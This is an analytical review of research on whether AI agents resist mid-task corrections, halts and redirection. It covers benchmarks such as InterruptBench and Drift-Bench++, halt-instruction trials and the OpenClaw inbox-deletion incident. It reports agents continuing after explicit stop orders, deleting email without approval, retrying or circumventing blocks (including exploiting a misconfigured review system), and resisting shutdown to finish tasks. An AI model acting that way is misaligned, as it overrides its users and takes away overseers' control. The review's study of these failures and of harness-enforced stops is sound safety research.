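Newer models seem less influenced by being told whose answer a position was. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) had eight models judge 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to prevent serious harm, on a seven-point scale. It then planted a position that the model had not favoured and told the model whose earlier answer it supposedly was. The table shows how often three of the older models came to prefer the planted position to their own.

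| Model | Described as the model's own answer | Described as the user's | Described as another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |

The other five models, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose a position described as their own previous answer only 12 to 42% of the time. Attributing the position to another AI lowered that rate by 5 to 27 percentage points.

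Small changes in wording can matter as much as ownership. Wang and Koch attribute the effect mainly to the word "your" in "Note that your previous answer was". With GPT-4o, the full wording succeeded in 80.6% of trials, but the rate fell to 24.2% without "Note that" and to 13.3% without "your". GPT-5.4 responded about equally to every version.

### A direction that carries an answer forward

Armstrong's experiments suggest how one answer can affect another inside the network. For each question, he subtracted the model's activation after an inserted "No" from its activation after an inserted "Yes" and called the difference the question's commitment direction. The more closely two questions' directions aligned, the more a yes to one tended to favour a yes to the other, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.85 across the 22 models.

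Much of each direction was common to all topics, including sports, foods and social groups. Armstrong removed this shared part in a range of layers by fixing the activations along it at their average value. This left at most 17% of the first answer's influence on the second in any model. Removing a random direction instead left 75 to 106% of that influence in the models trained to act as assistants.

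The word "commitment" can mislead here, because a yes to one question often makes a yes to the next less likely. An inserted "Yes" had this effect for most pairs of questions in 15 of the 19 assistant models. In all three models without assistant training, it made a second yes more likely for most pairs. Some of this may be sensible, since a model that calls chess a sport has reason to deny that chess is mainly a hobby. But that reasoning cannot explain why one Qwen model showed a positive influence in 12% of pairs when prompted to answer as a survey respondent and in 81% when prompted to answer as a helpful assistant.

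In the double well, a choice persists only if the system reinforces it. If a is negative, the only valley is in the middle, so the state returns to indecision. Armstrong's second question always differed from his first, so his results do not show that an agent's plan opposes itself. When Kumaran's models saw their earlier answer to the same question, they became more confident.

Removing the commitment direction from an agent to test whether a weaker correction then suffices would give a result that is hard to interpret, because the direction also carries part of the model's general tendency to say yes or no. Even with an adjustment that avoided most of the damage, removal reversed 40% of one model's answers to questions asked on their own.

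### Planted positions under correction

Wang and Koch also tested whether models keep a planted position after being corrected. Whenever a model adopted one, they presented the dilemma again with an argument for the model's original judgement. Seven of the eight models kept the planted position in 26 to 47% of these cases, with GPT-4o at 26%, GPT-5.4 at 27% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 47%. Qwen-2.5 kept it in 86%. Wang and Koch interpret this as path dependence, meaning that a model defends a position because it committed to it one round earlier.

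The experiment does not establish this, because the correction was a separate request that stated the planted position again. The model therefore saw two opposing messages, and it may have kept the planted position because the message supporting it was more persuasive. A better test would keep the model's adoption of the position in the conversation but leave out the repeated message. If the model then kept the position more often than in a fresh conversation with the same counterargument, the earlier adoption would be the likely cause.

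GPT-4o kept planted positions at similar rates, 23 to 32%, whether the prompt had presented them as the model's previous answer, an instruction or other people's opinion. Wang and Koch infer that what makes a model adopt a position is separate from what makes it keep one. Selection could also explain the result. A weak message succeeds mainly on dilemmas where the model could easily accept the planted position, and such positions may survive correction for the same reason.

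Models also moved a smaller share of the distance when the requested change was larger. In a related experiment, the prompt reminded the model of its own judgement and argued for a different one. Models moved 30 to 50% of the way to the new position when it was at most two points from their original judgement on the scale, but only 7 to 24% when it was four or more points away. In the double well, a stronger push is always more effective, so an argument for a bigger change should not be treated as a larger correction dose. The pattern may be specific to moral judgements, since a small test with 17 factual questions mostly did not reproduce it.

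### Whether investment deepens commitment

People often put more into a failing project because of what they have already spent on it, a tendency called the sunk-cost effect or escalation of commitment. An agent that behaved this way would become harder to redirect as it worked, even if the remaining work was not worth doing.

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini a classic test from psychology. Playing a company's finance executive, the model put $10 million into one of two divisions, learned how that division had performed and then divided another $20 million between the two. In other runs, a predecessor had made the first investment. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division that received the first investment.

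| First investment made by | After poor results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

People in the original study escalated most when they were responsible for a failing investment, but the model gave a failing division slightly less when it had chosen that division itself.

When o4-mini advised another executive, it endorsed none of 500 proposals to reinvest in a failing division. But it also endorsed only 12.6% of proposals to move the money to the other division, so the first result may partly reflect a tendency to reject either plan.

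When two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing investment and decided together, they escalated in 46.2% of runs if one copy had the final say and in 99.2% if they were equals. Agreement between peers may have reinforced the first choice. In Wang and Koch's group discussions, the five more capable models kept or gained confidence in their first judgement as long as at least one of three peers supported it.

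But the 99.2% figure needs checking. Barkett and colleagues report that pairs gave the consumer products division an average of 46.2% of the money in one condition and 99.2% in the other, which are identical to the escalation rates. Those averages would give about 73% overall, but the reported overall average is 48.7%. The results are also not directly comparable with those from the study of single models, which measured dollars, whereas this study classified each run as escalating or not.

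In a final experiment, the prompt cast o4-mini as an executive who had championed a failing division for over two decades, held stock options tied to it, and faced a divorce and a child's college fees. The model gave the division an average of 69% of $50 million. This shows that a role can make a model favour a failing project, but it does not isolate the effect of past investment, because the stock options gave the executive a present reason to support the division.

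In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Adding a sentence about money already spent changed how often the model continued a project by at most 1.9 percentage points in any of 12 conditions, compared with about 35 points in people. Bose also cites a study that found weak or negligible effects in eight other models.

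These prompts made past spending unlikely to affect the choice, because they stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. When the case for stopping is overwhelming, a moderate pull towards continuing will not change the choice. In the double well, a push far above the threshold succeeds at both a = 1 and a = 2, so its success does not show whether the valley is shallow or deep.

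A more sensitive method varies the reward for giving up. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) applied such a method to language models, using a fishing game that psychologists had designed to study persistence. The method estimates the indifference point, the value of abandoning a goal at which a player is equally likely to abandon it or persist. A point above zero means that the player persists for too long, as people generally do. Most of the models differed from people, to varying degrees. Using the same method on an agent partway through a task would come close to measuring a correction dose, though the agent would be responding to a better offer instead of a user's message.

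### Ten steps down a dead end

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) reports the one of these experiments that is closest to an agent's own plan. The agents searched small collections of invented documents to answer questions such as which organisation the curator of the "Norwick Trials" had founded. One trail of documents led from the curator to the answer, and another led from the organising committee to an unrelated company.

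Before an agent began, the researchers added 10 searches along the wrong trail to its record, written as its own tool calls. A control group received 10 searches of the same form and length through irrelevant documents. The agent then had 12 tool calls of its own, and the researchers counted a switch if any of its searches returned mostly documents from the right trail.

The dead-end history reduced switching in eight of the nine models, which included Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. The control histories were equally long, so length cannot explain the difference. In seven of the eight, switching fell by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points but stayed above 80% of runs. Qwen3-Next was affected far more. It switched in 100% of runs with no history, 87% with the control history and 23.5% with the dead-end history. Most of its drop appeared after just two dead-end steps.

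A self-sustaining plan could explain the reduction, but the prompt also encouraged the agent to persist. After the dead-end searches, a user message told the agent to "Continue your investigation from where you left off", and an agent that took this literally would stay on the wrong trail. The irrelevant searches in the control group left no clear trail to follow. A cleaner experiment would end both histories with only the original question.

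The agents also had not chosen the wrong trail themselves. In an exploratory variant, they did their own searching while misleading results steered them towards it. Many runs ended before the agent reached a normal search, but agents that did reach one generally switched. This is weak evidence that following the trail through their own searches did not keep them on it.

Describing the earlier work as a previous assistant's had no detectable effect on any model, which seems to conflict with Kumaran's result. But for this comparison, Xiao and Yu put a summary of the searches in the user's message under both descriptions, so nothing appeared in the model's own turn. Their models are also newer, and Wang and Koch found that such labels have less influence on newer models. If an agent persists mainly because of the content of its past steps, telling it that somebody else took those steps will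 not make it change course.

An agent can also persist because of the evidence it chooses to collect. In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, a user suggested a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check. The accuracy of the two GPT-5.6 models fell by more than 40 percentage points, largely because their searches turned up documents that contradicted the suggestion less often. GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 opened such documents about as often as before but still answered wrongly more often. Three larger Claude models showed no detectable effect.

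In the first case, the agent never finds the contrary evidence, so it needs better searches. In the second, the agent sees the evidence but keeps its answer, which is closer to what one would expect from an attractor basin. However, the suggestion came from the user, and hypotheses that the agents proposed themselves had smaller and less consistent effects.

None of these experiments includes a user who changes the request while an agent is carrying out a plan of its own. In a real task, the work already done can also be useful, which can make it reasonable to continue. Suppose an agent has converted 40 of 60 files when the user mentions a slight preference for another format. Finishing in the original format takes 20 more conversions and switching takes 60, so an agent that asks before starting over is not showing a sunk-cost effect.

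An experiment could isolate the effect of past effort only if the earlier work were useless. One agent could spend 40 steps on a method that fails and produces nothing reusable, then choose between a repaired version of that method and a new one, each needing 20 steps. A second agent would face the same choice without the 40 wasted steps. If the first agent needed a stronger message than the second to choose the new method, the past effort itself would have made it harder to redirect.

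## Agents whose user changes the request mid-task

In InterruptBench, Zou and colleagues' test of web agents, the user changes the request while the agent is carrying out its own plan. The 165 tasks run on working copies of five websites: a forum, a code-hosting service, a shop, a shop management system, and a map.

### One request, changed three ways

For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote three opening requests that differ from the real one. The first leaves out a detail, the second gets a detail wrong and the third contains an extra condition. A later message adds the missing detail, revises the wrong one or retracts the extra condition, so all three versions end in the same final request. Zou and colleagues checked by hand that the agent needed each message to solve the task.

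The agent first works through the opening request without interruption. The software then replays the first 60% of that run, inserts the user's message and lets the agent continue. Nothing resets, so open pages and half-filled forms stay as they were. A program checks the result against the final request.

In the control runs, the agent never receives the message, but the program still judges it against the final request. The table shows success rates with the message and, in brackets, without it. They follow from the published counts of tasks that each model solved in one run, both or neither. (Two of the captions swap the labels for these outcomes, but the definitions in the main text fit the success curves.)

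| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

Most successes came soon after the message. When the user added a detail, Opus had solved about 50% of the tasks within 10 further actions and 55% within 30. Sonnet went from 40% to 44% over the same range, and Haiku from 33% to 38%. Success rates probably level off partly because many agents have submitted an answer by then. The number of actions before a success also includes those needed to finish the task, as well as any needed to change course.

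These models date from 2025, and current ones are much more capable, so the comparisons between conditions matter more than the success rates themselves.

### Why agents fail after a change

Even Opus failed almost half the tasks after a revision, but this may be because the final requests were hard rather than because it stuck to its old plan. Zou and colleagues compare the interrupted agents with agents that never received the message, not with agents that had the final request from the start, so the table can't show how many of the failures the interruption itself caused.

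The final request is the same in all three kinds of change, so comparing them helps show why agents fail. A revision requires the agent to drop something it was pursuing, while an addition often just requires it to do more. If old plans were the main obstacle, agents should fail far more often on revisions than on additions. All six models did worse on revisions, but only by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Having to drop the old detail may therefore cause a few failures, but most probably have another cause.

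However, an addition can also require an agent to give up an earlier choice. In the map task with the route to Carnegie Mellon University, the user did not name a starting point at first, so the agent chose downtown Pittsburgh. When the user later named Randyland as the starting point, the failing agent left downtown Pittsburgh in the form. Some additions may therefore have met as much resistance as revisions, which would make the comparison between them less informative.

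An agent that ignored the message should write about as much as it did in its control run. On additions where both runs failed, Haiku wrote 2,624 more tokens with the message than without it, Sonnet 1,128 more and Opus 351 more, so these models evidently tried to act on it. Mistral wrote only 36 more tokens, little more than 1% of its usual total, which is closer to what we would expect if it had ignored the message.

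Zou and colleagues also tested tasks in which the user made three successive changes of mixed kinds. Success rose as the messages arrived, mainly because the agent did not have the full request until the last one. The final request was again the same, so success after all three changes can be compared with success after a single change. Sonnet (41%) and Haiku (39%) did about as well as they had with a single change. Opus fell to 42%, at least 10 points below its single-change results, and the other three models also did worse. DeepSeek solved no more tasks after the third message than after the second, although the third contained information it needed.

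Several abandoned plans might leave more old text and form values that interfere with the new request. But the agent also has to combine three corrections into one request, which is harder even for an agent with no earlier plan. Giving a fresh agent the opening request and all three corrections at once would distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether later corrections work less well

To test whether late corrections succeed less often than early ones, Zou and colleagues inserted the message at four points in the original run.

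| Model | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.3% | 55.8% | 54.5% | 57.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.3% | 44.2% | 41.2% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3 | 31.5% | 32.7% | 27.3% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30.3% | 29.7% | 27.9% | 24.2% |

They conclude that large models do better when the message comes late because they can reuse their earlier work, while smaller models become entangled in theirs. The evidence for this is weak. With 165 tasks per condition, the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 5 percentage points if the runs are treated as independent. Chance would produce a difference as large as Opus's 10-point gain about 8% of the time. The declines in the other three models are smaller and could easily be due to chance.

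The table omits two models because their published results contain what look like copying errors. For messages sent at 40% or later, Haiku's results match DeepSeek's exactly on every website. Haiku's listed success rate for messages sent at 60% is 27.9%, but in the main experiment, with the same timing, it succeeded at least 37% of the time after every kind of change. Mistral's results at 80% are also identical to Qwen's. Without the duplicates, the results give little support for a difference between large and small models.

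Even an accurate measurement of success would not show whether agents need stronger corrections later in a task, because InterruptBench's messages are all plain statements of what the user wants. Researchers would need to vary the strength of the message as well as its timing.

An agent's progress through a task is also a rough guide to its commitment. Forty percent of the way through, one agent may still be reading while another has already submitted a form. Aligning an agent's runs to the first consequential action in each might reveal a change that averaging hides, as aligning trials to the moment of commitment did in Luo's rats.

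A change can also arrive before the model has acted. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues studied this in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025), where users interrupted models mid-reasoning or updated the problem. According to Zou and colleagues, performance dropped severely. A reasoning model has no web form to hold old values, so this failure does not depend on an environment. It could come from text that supports the old answer or from difficulty combining the two versions of the problem.

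### Advice before the first edit

A coding agent's first attempt to edit source code is a natural point at which to time a correction. In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined 500 runs in which Qwen3-coder tried to fix bugs in real software projects. The median run was 60% complete when the agent first tried to edit the project's source code. Until then, it mostly read files, reproduced the bug and ran tests.

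Their system blocks that first edit before it takes effect. It sends the task and the record so far to a second model, the planner, which diagnoses the bug and proposes a repair. The system then adds this plan to the agent's conversation as a user message. The agent continues with its files and record intact, and can follow the plan or try its own edit again.

With GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner, this single message raised Qwen3-coder's success rate by 14.7 to 16.8%, depending on the harness and the set of tasks. LivePlan, a rival system, asks for advice only when simple rules detect misbehaviour, such as repetition or a lack of progress. PAUSE's success rate was 3.2% higher than LivePlan's on one set of tasks and 3.7% on another, at a similar planner cost. PAUSE did about as well as SICA, which reviews the agent's work at intervals, at 11 to 15% of SICA's planner cost.

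PAUSE's advantage over LivePlan fits the idea that preventing a bad plan takes less input than reversing one. But LivePlan advises only agents that trigger one of its rules, so an agent that works neatly towards the wrong repair may never get help. PAUSE advises every agent that tries to edit the source code. The difference could therefore come from which agents receive advice as well as when they receive it.

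Patel and colleagues also compared different times for giving the advice and found that it worked best at the first edit. Before then the planner had too little evidence, and afterwards the plan had to overturn work because the agent had "committed to and built on its own changes". That is close to the attractor account, but a late plan also leaves the agent with more code to undo and fewer steps to undo it.

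Researchers could separate these effects by holding the advice constant. They could save the planner's message and give it to some agents before the first edit and to others ten steps later. A third group would also get the message ten steps later, but only after the original files and step budget had been restored. If the third group did as well as the first, the need to undo work would explain the delay's effect. If it did worse, the likely cause would be the agents' record of their own edits.

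Patel and colleagues did something similar with 223 failed runs. They restored each run to a point shortly before the first edit, added a plan and let the agent continue. The agent then solved 79 of the tasks (35.4%). Restoring the files and the record removed everything the agent had built on its mistake, so these recoveries do not show that advice can make an agent abandon an established plan. The agent might also have solved some of the tasks on a second attempt without advice.

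### Acknowledging a new goal and reaching it

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) measures how quickly an agent adapts when the user changes goals, which success at the end of a task does not show. In each of its 315 customer-service tasks, a simulated user has a list of goals, such as logging in to a bank, reviewing transactions and disputing a charge. When the user moves to a new goal, the benchmark counts the turns until the agent acknowledges it, until the agent first uses a relevant tool, and until the agent achieves the goal.

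Suppose a user changes goals at turn 10. The agent acknowledges the change at turn 12, calls a relevant tool at turn 13 and finishes at turn 15, giving recovery times of 2, 3 and 5 turns. The first two are more relevant to plan lock-in, because the third also depends on how much work the new goal requires.

The headline recovery rate uses only the first stage. It counts a change as recovered if the agent ever acknowledges the new goal and does not transfer the user to a human. The next table compares this rate with a task score that gives partial credit for correct actions, communication and compliance with policy.

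| Domain | Model | Changes recovered | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 92.2% | 59.5% |
| Airline | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.2% | 69.9% |
| Airline | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.6% | 40.0% |
| Retail | GPT-4o | 88.0% | 50.7% |
| Retail | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.5% | 79.6% |
| Retail | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.5% | 51.3% |

On the airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from more changes than Claude but scored lower. The recovery rate cannot distinguish an agent that acknowledges a new goal but fails to pursue it from one that understands the goal but lacks the skill to achieve it. The agents on Munirathinam's server failed in the first way when they acknowledged the halt and carried on.

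Gemini's low rate looks more like persistence. Rana and colleagues report that Gemini often continued with its earlier plan for several turns. In their example of slow recovery, a user says "Actually, can we do something else first?" and the agent keeps listing transactions for two more turns. But the user's message doesn't yet give the agent a new task to switch to.

Many of the changes would not have required the agent to abandon anything. The simulated user could move to a new goal after four turns on one goal, after a helpful step, or when the agent asked whether there was anything else. In the last case, the agent had probably finished its earlier plan. A high recovery rate on such changes is weak evidence that the agent would give up an unfinished plan.

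### Counting answers to the old request

A better sign of persistence is a final result that would have satisfied the old request. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Beyond Oracle Communication* with Drift-Bench++, which adapts the online shopping test WebShop and customer-service tasks for a retailer and an airline. When an agent fails after the user changes the goal, software checks whether its final submission would have met the old goal. Staleness is the share of these failures in which it would have.

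The test counts only changes that alter the correct answer. For example, if the user switches from black jeans to grey ones and the agent submits a black pair that meets the original request, the failure is stale. Submitting a pair in the wrong size is not a stale failure, because it meets neither request.

In Drift-Bench++, the simulated user's goal can shift during the conversation without announcement, and the agent has to discover the new goal by asking questions or learning from a rejected submission. The user starts with 10 points of patience by default and loses 2 for each question and 4 for each rejection. The opening request also contains an error or omission. An answer to the old goal may therefore come from an agent that would have changed course immediately if the user had told it to.

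On WebShop, staleness ranged from 4.4 to 9.7% in the main comparison of methods, which all used DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These low figures are weak evidence that agents rarely persist with an old goal. The highest came from an agent that could not ask questions, so it had little chance of learning the new goal, yet over 90% of its failures did not satisfy the old one.

WebShop accepts only a fully correct purchase, so an agent still pursuing the old goal will often fail to achieve it. An agent can also switch products after a rejection without learning what the user now wants. Low staleness on this test is therefore weak evidence against lock-in.

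Staleness was far higher in the customer-service tasks, at 34 to 83% for the retailer and 32 to 57% for the airline across five models and three ways of handling questions. One likely reason is that actions such as exchanging an item stay in the database. If an agent completes the old request, learns of the change and then fails at the new one, the database still contains everything the old request required, so the test would count the agent as stale even though it had changed its plan.

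Staleness can also rise even as agents get better at following the user. The table shows results for GPT-5.5 on the retail tasks. The last column is the failure rate times staleness, which estimates how often an agent ended with the old goal satisfied and the new one unmet.

| Agent's approach | Succeeded after a change | Staleness of the failures | Ended at the old goal, as share of all changed tasks |
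|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 26.6% | 62.1% | 46% |
| Asks when unsure | 55.1% | 82.8% | 37% |
| Asks, keeps notes and checks them | 73.8% | 77.2% | 20% |

The agent in the last row keeps a list of what the user wants, marks items that later messages have overruled, and checks each proposal against the list. It also learns from earlier tasks which questions are useful. It ended at the old goal less than half as often as the agent that never asks, though a larger share of its failures were stale. Much of the apparent persistence therefore came from missing information or poor record-keeping, which an agent can fix without becoming more willing to accept correction.

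Even so, agents that asked succeeded less often when the user's goal could change. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the retail tasks, the agent that asks when unsure succeeded in 87% of tasks when the goal stayed fixed and 68% when it could change. The agent that keeps notes succeeded in 86% and 71%, respectively.

Applying the staleness measure to InterruptBench would test lock-in much more cleanly, because the changes in InterruptBench are explicit. Its control runs contain each agent's answer to the opening request, so researchers could check how often a failed answer after a revision matches the control answer. A match would suggest that the agent had kept to its old course, while a different wrong answer would suggest that it had tried to change but failed. Researchers would also need to check the environment, since an old value left in a form can produce a match even if the agent has no commitment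 to the plan.

### Corrections in ordinary use

Zhang and colleagues also looked for miscommunication and changed goals in 16,596 sessions from ten weeks of use of a commercial agent platform similar to OpenClaw. Each session had at least two user messages. Two language models judged whether a later message repaired, revised or changed the original request, not counting routine follow-ups and approvals. Among the sessions where the two judgments matched, 23.7% contained some mismatch between the request and what the user wanted.

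Sessions with a mismatch used more tool calls and received lower scores than similar sessions without one. Some of the difference may come from how the agent responded to the correction, but a longer session also gives the user more chances to correct something. The figures do not measure how often an agent resisted a correction.

Developers correct their agents more often than that, according to SWE-chat's counts of interruptions and pushback. Most of those corrections come after the agent has finished a turn. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn lasted only about 20 seconds, but one in a thousand ran for 55 minutes or more. A correction after a finished turn may be easier to follow than one in the middle of a long run.

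Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or pushed back in about half. In the retail tasks, GPT-5.5 ended at the old goal less often when it could ask questions, so asking more often might prevent some of this pushback.

There is some evidence that coding agents act on corrections. They replaced about 8% of their code before the user committed it to the project, typically because the user had pushed back and asked for a new version. But we can't tell from this figure how many requests for a rewrite the agents failed to follow. In the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings, common problems included work unrelated to the request and interruptions that ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful. When a user gives up at that point, we can't tell whether the agent would have accepted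 a correction.

SWE-Together, a later test, turns these sessions into tasks that researchers can rerun with a simulated user. Researchers could give one agent a real correction after it has done the original work, and give another the corrected request from the start. If both began from the same files, any gap between their results would measure the effect of the first agent's own record. Repeating the comparison with weaker and stronger wordings would show how strongly a correction must be worded to close that gap.

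## Agents told to stop, and agents whose plan is failing

Stopping takes almost no skill, so a halt tests an agent's willingness more directly than a revised request does.

### Noticing a halt and obeying it

In Munirathinam's server check, the agent received an identically worded halt instruction either as a message in the conversation or at the end of a command's output. A follow-up repeated the command-output version with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

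| Models | Where the halt appeared | Mentioned it in the final message | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini (follow-up) | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (follow-up) | Command output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Moving the halt into the conversation made the OpenAI models mention it every time, but it did not make them stop. Gemini also mentioned the halt and continued anyway in at least three runs. It is less certain whether the OpenAI models overlooked the halts in command output, because an agent could read a halt and dismiss it without mentioning it.

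An agent might be right to dismiss a halt instruction that appears in command output, because developers train models to resist instructions that attackers plant in such places. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 99.79% success rate for the model's defence against such instructions in an internal test. A model with this training has a good reason to ignore the halt, even if it is only weakly committed to its plan.

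That makes Munirathinam's results for newer models hard to interpret. On a simulated task, six models received the instruction to halt in a tool's output. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 trials. The other five, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each stopped in at most 5 of 20 trials, and in 8 of 100 altogether. Nobody sent these models the same instruction in the conversation, where it would have looked less like an attack.

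The conversation trials are therefore the study's best evidence of plan lock-in, but here too the agents may simply have been finishing up. The health check took about four harmless commands, and an agent might have had only two left. Munirathinam acknowledges that the measure cannot distinguish finishing up from ignoring the instruction to stop, although the specification counts both as failures.

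The trials also provide little evidence about basin depth. Munirathinam used only one wording of the halt instruction, so the strength of the instruction did not vary. The models ignored the halt in every trial, whether it came after the first command or the second, so the results could not show whether commitment was stronger at the later point.

### A refusal before the work begins

Munirathinam also tested how agents respond to a notice shown at login, before they have run any commands. The notice identified the server as a production system, prohibited automated access, and told AI agents to disconnect and report back. An agent counted as withdrawing if it ran no commands. The table compares these results with those for the halts on the same server, combining both places where the halt appeared.

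| Model | Withdrew when refused at login | Stopped when halted mid-task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The OpenAI models' behavior is consistent with hysteresis, because a message that keeps them from starting the work doesn't stop them once they have started. An unfamiliar format can't fully explain why GPT-4o-mini ignored the notice to halt, since both notices opened with a similar machine-readable code and it obeyed the one at login every time.

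But too much else changed between the two tests. The login notice cited a standing ban on automated access, so an agent that ignored it was breaking a rule about who may use the server. The halt cited only an operator's request. The login task was a single check of disk space, while the halt test involved several checks and a summary. The login notice also appeared before the agent had any results, whereas a halt in command output came after figures the agent had asked for.

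A model's response to a refusal also depends partly on who it thinks is entitled to refuse. In a smaller test, GPT-4o withdrew at login in all five trials, but in only one of five when its system prompt said that the server's owner had authorised the check. Claude Code withdrew in both of its trials with the same authorisation, because it gave more weight to the server's notice than to a claim in its prompt.

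Gemini obeyed the halt more often mid-task than at login, the opposite of what hysteresis predicts. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time, so the reversal may not be real. A proper test would use the same health check in every run and send the same halt in the same place, in some runs before the first command and in others after the second.

### Newer models after a refusal

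More recent evidence comes from two OpenAI tests of GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both begin just after something has blocked the agent during an office task. In one, a second model has judged a command unsafe and told the agent not to try anything substantively similar. In the other, the agent has run into a barrier in the environment, such as an access-denied error.

| What blocked the agent | GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round it | GPT-6 Astra tried to get round it |
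|---|---|---|
| A second model's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| A barrier in the environment | 64% | 19% |

Most of Sol's failures after a refusal were simple retries. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited a badly configured review system to avoid review. OpenAI built both tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra had not trained on them. It ran the tests without the additional safeguards used with the deployed models.

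The explicit refusal may have worked better because it stated what the agent must not do, while an agent that gets an error message has to infer that it should stop looking for another route. The tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that a clearer message is a larger dose.

The refusal in these tests blocks one way of doing the task, but the user presumably still wants the result, so these tests also don't measure how agents respond when a user tells them to stop. Every run starts right after the block, so the tests cannot show whether an agent becomes harder to stop as it works. They do show that persistence can differ greatly between two models from the same developer, so current models may not respond to Munirathinam's halt as GPT-4o did. Munirathinam also cites separate tests in which some models resisted shutdown so that they could finish a task.

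### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

Summer Yue's inbox shows how hard it is, outside an experiment, to tell whether an agent resisted an instruction or the instruction failed to reach it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced Yue's posts and described the screenshot of her chat. Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but by her account the real one was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction.

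The screenshot shows that at 6:00 PM, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands to delete email, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

OpenClaw did not leave stopping entirely to the model, so this may not be a simple case of an agent defying three orders. PC Gamer reported a reply telling Yue that the single word "stop" would have aborted the run, but Yue never sent that word on its own. Release notes published just afterwards (OpenClaw, 2026) list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as new phrases that trigger an abort. Punctuation could now follow a phrase, but the phrase still had to be the whole message, which suggests why Yue's wording mattered. Two of Yue's three messages would have matched the new list.

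A message that did not trigger an abort went through the ordinary queue. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, a later documentation page, the harness can hold such a message until the run ends or try to pass it on once the current tool calls end, which is now the default. If one of those calls was a loop that deleted email, Yue's messages would have waited while the loop ran. It is unclear which setting her agent used.

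Her agent later appeared to confess. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes an exchange in which Yue complained that the agent had deleted email without her approval, and it replied, "I violated it. You're right to be upset." This reply does not establish that the agent still had her instruction all along, because a model can apologise for whatever its user accuses it of, and the agent may have found the instruction again in its saved history.

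The apology is therefore weak evidence that the agent still had the original instruction, and its failure to stop may not have been resistance. If the model read "Stop don't do anything" and then issued another deletion, that would be plan lock-in. A log of when each message entered the context would show whether this happened. The public record consists of Yue's account and screenshots, which show when she sent her messages but not when the model read them.

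A stop enforced by the harness does not depend on the agent's compliance. Munirathinam tested a program that scans each tool result for a halt instruction and ends the run when it finds one. As its design guaranteed, it stopped all 120 runs that contained a halt, across six models, and it never stopped a run without one. Joshi points out that a harness that checks for a stop only once per step can let one more tool start, and that checking before every tool start and every request to the model prevents this.

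### Coding agents that cannot finish

An agent can also persist when nobody has told it to stop but its own results show that it cannot succeed. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Knowing When to Stop*, using 102 bug-fixing tasks and twelve faults in the environment, such as read-only source files. Six of the faults were persistent barriers, which only outside help could remove. The agent made the failed attempts itself, whereas in the sunk-cost experiments a prompt usually described the failed investment.

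The team needed to know when each agent had seen enough to conclude that it was stuck. They call this point t*, the first step by which

F ≥ k, D = 1 and R = 1

F is the longest run of consecutive calls that failed in the expected way, and k is the number required. D becomes 1 once the output has shown the cause. R is 1 from the start for every fault except a missing software package, where it becomes 1 after an attempt to install or download the package has failed.

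The value of k depends on the fault. The error from a read-only file system identifies the problem, so one failure is enough. A permanently lost connection to the environment takes three failures to recognize, because a temporary loss produces the same error twice and then clears.

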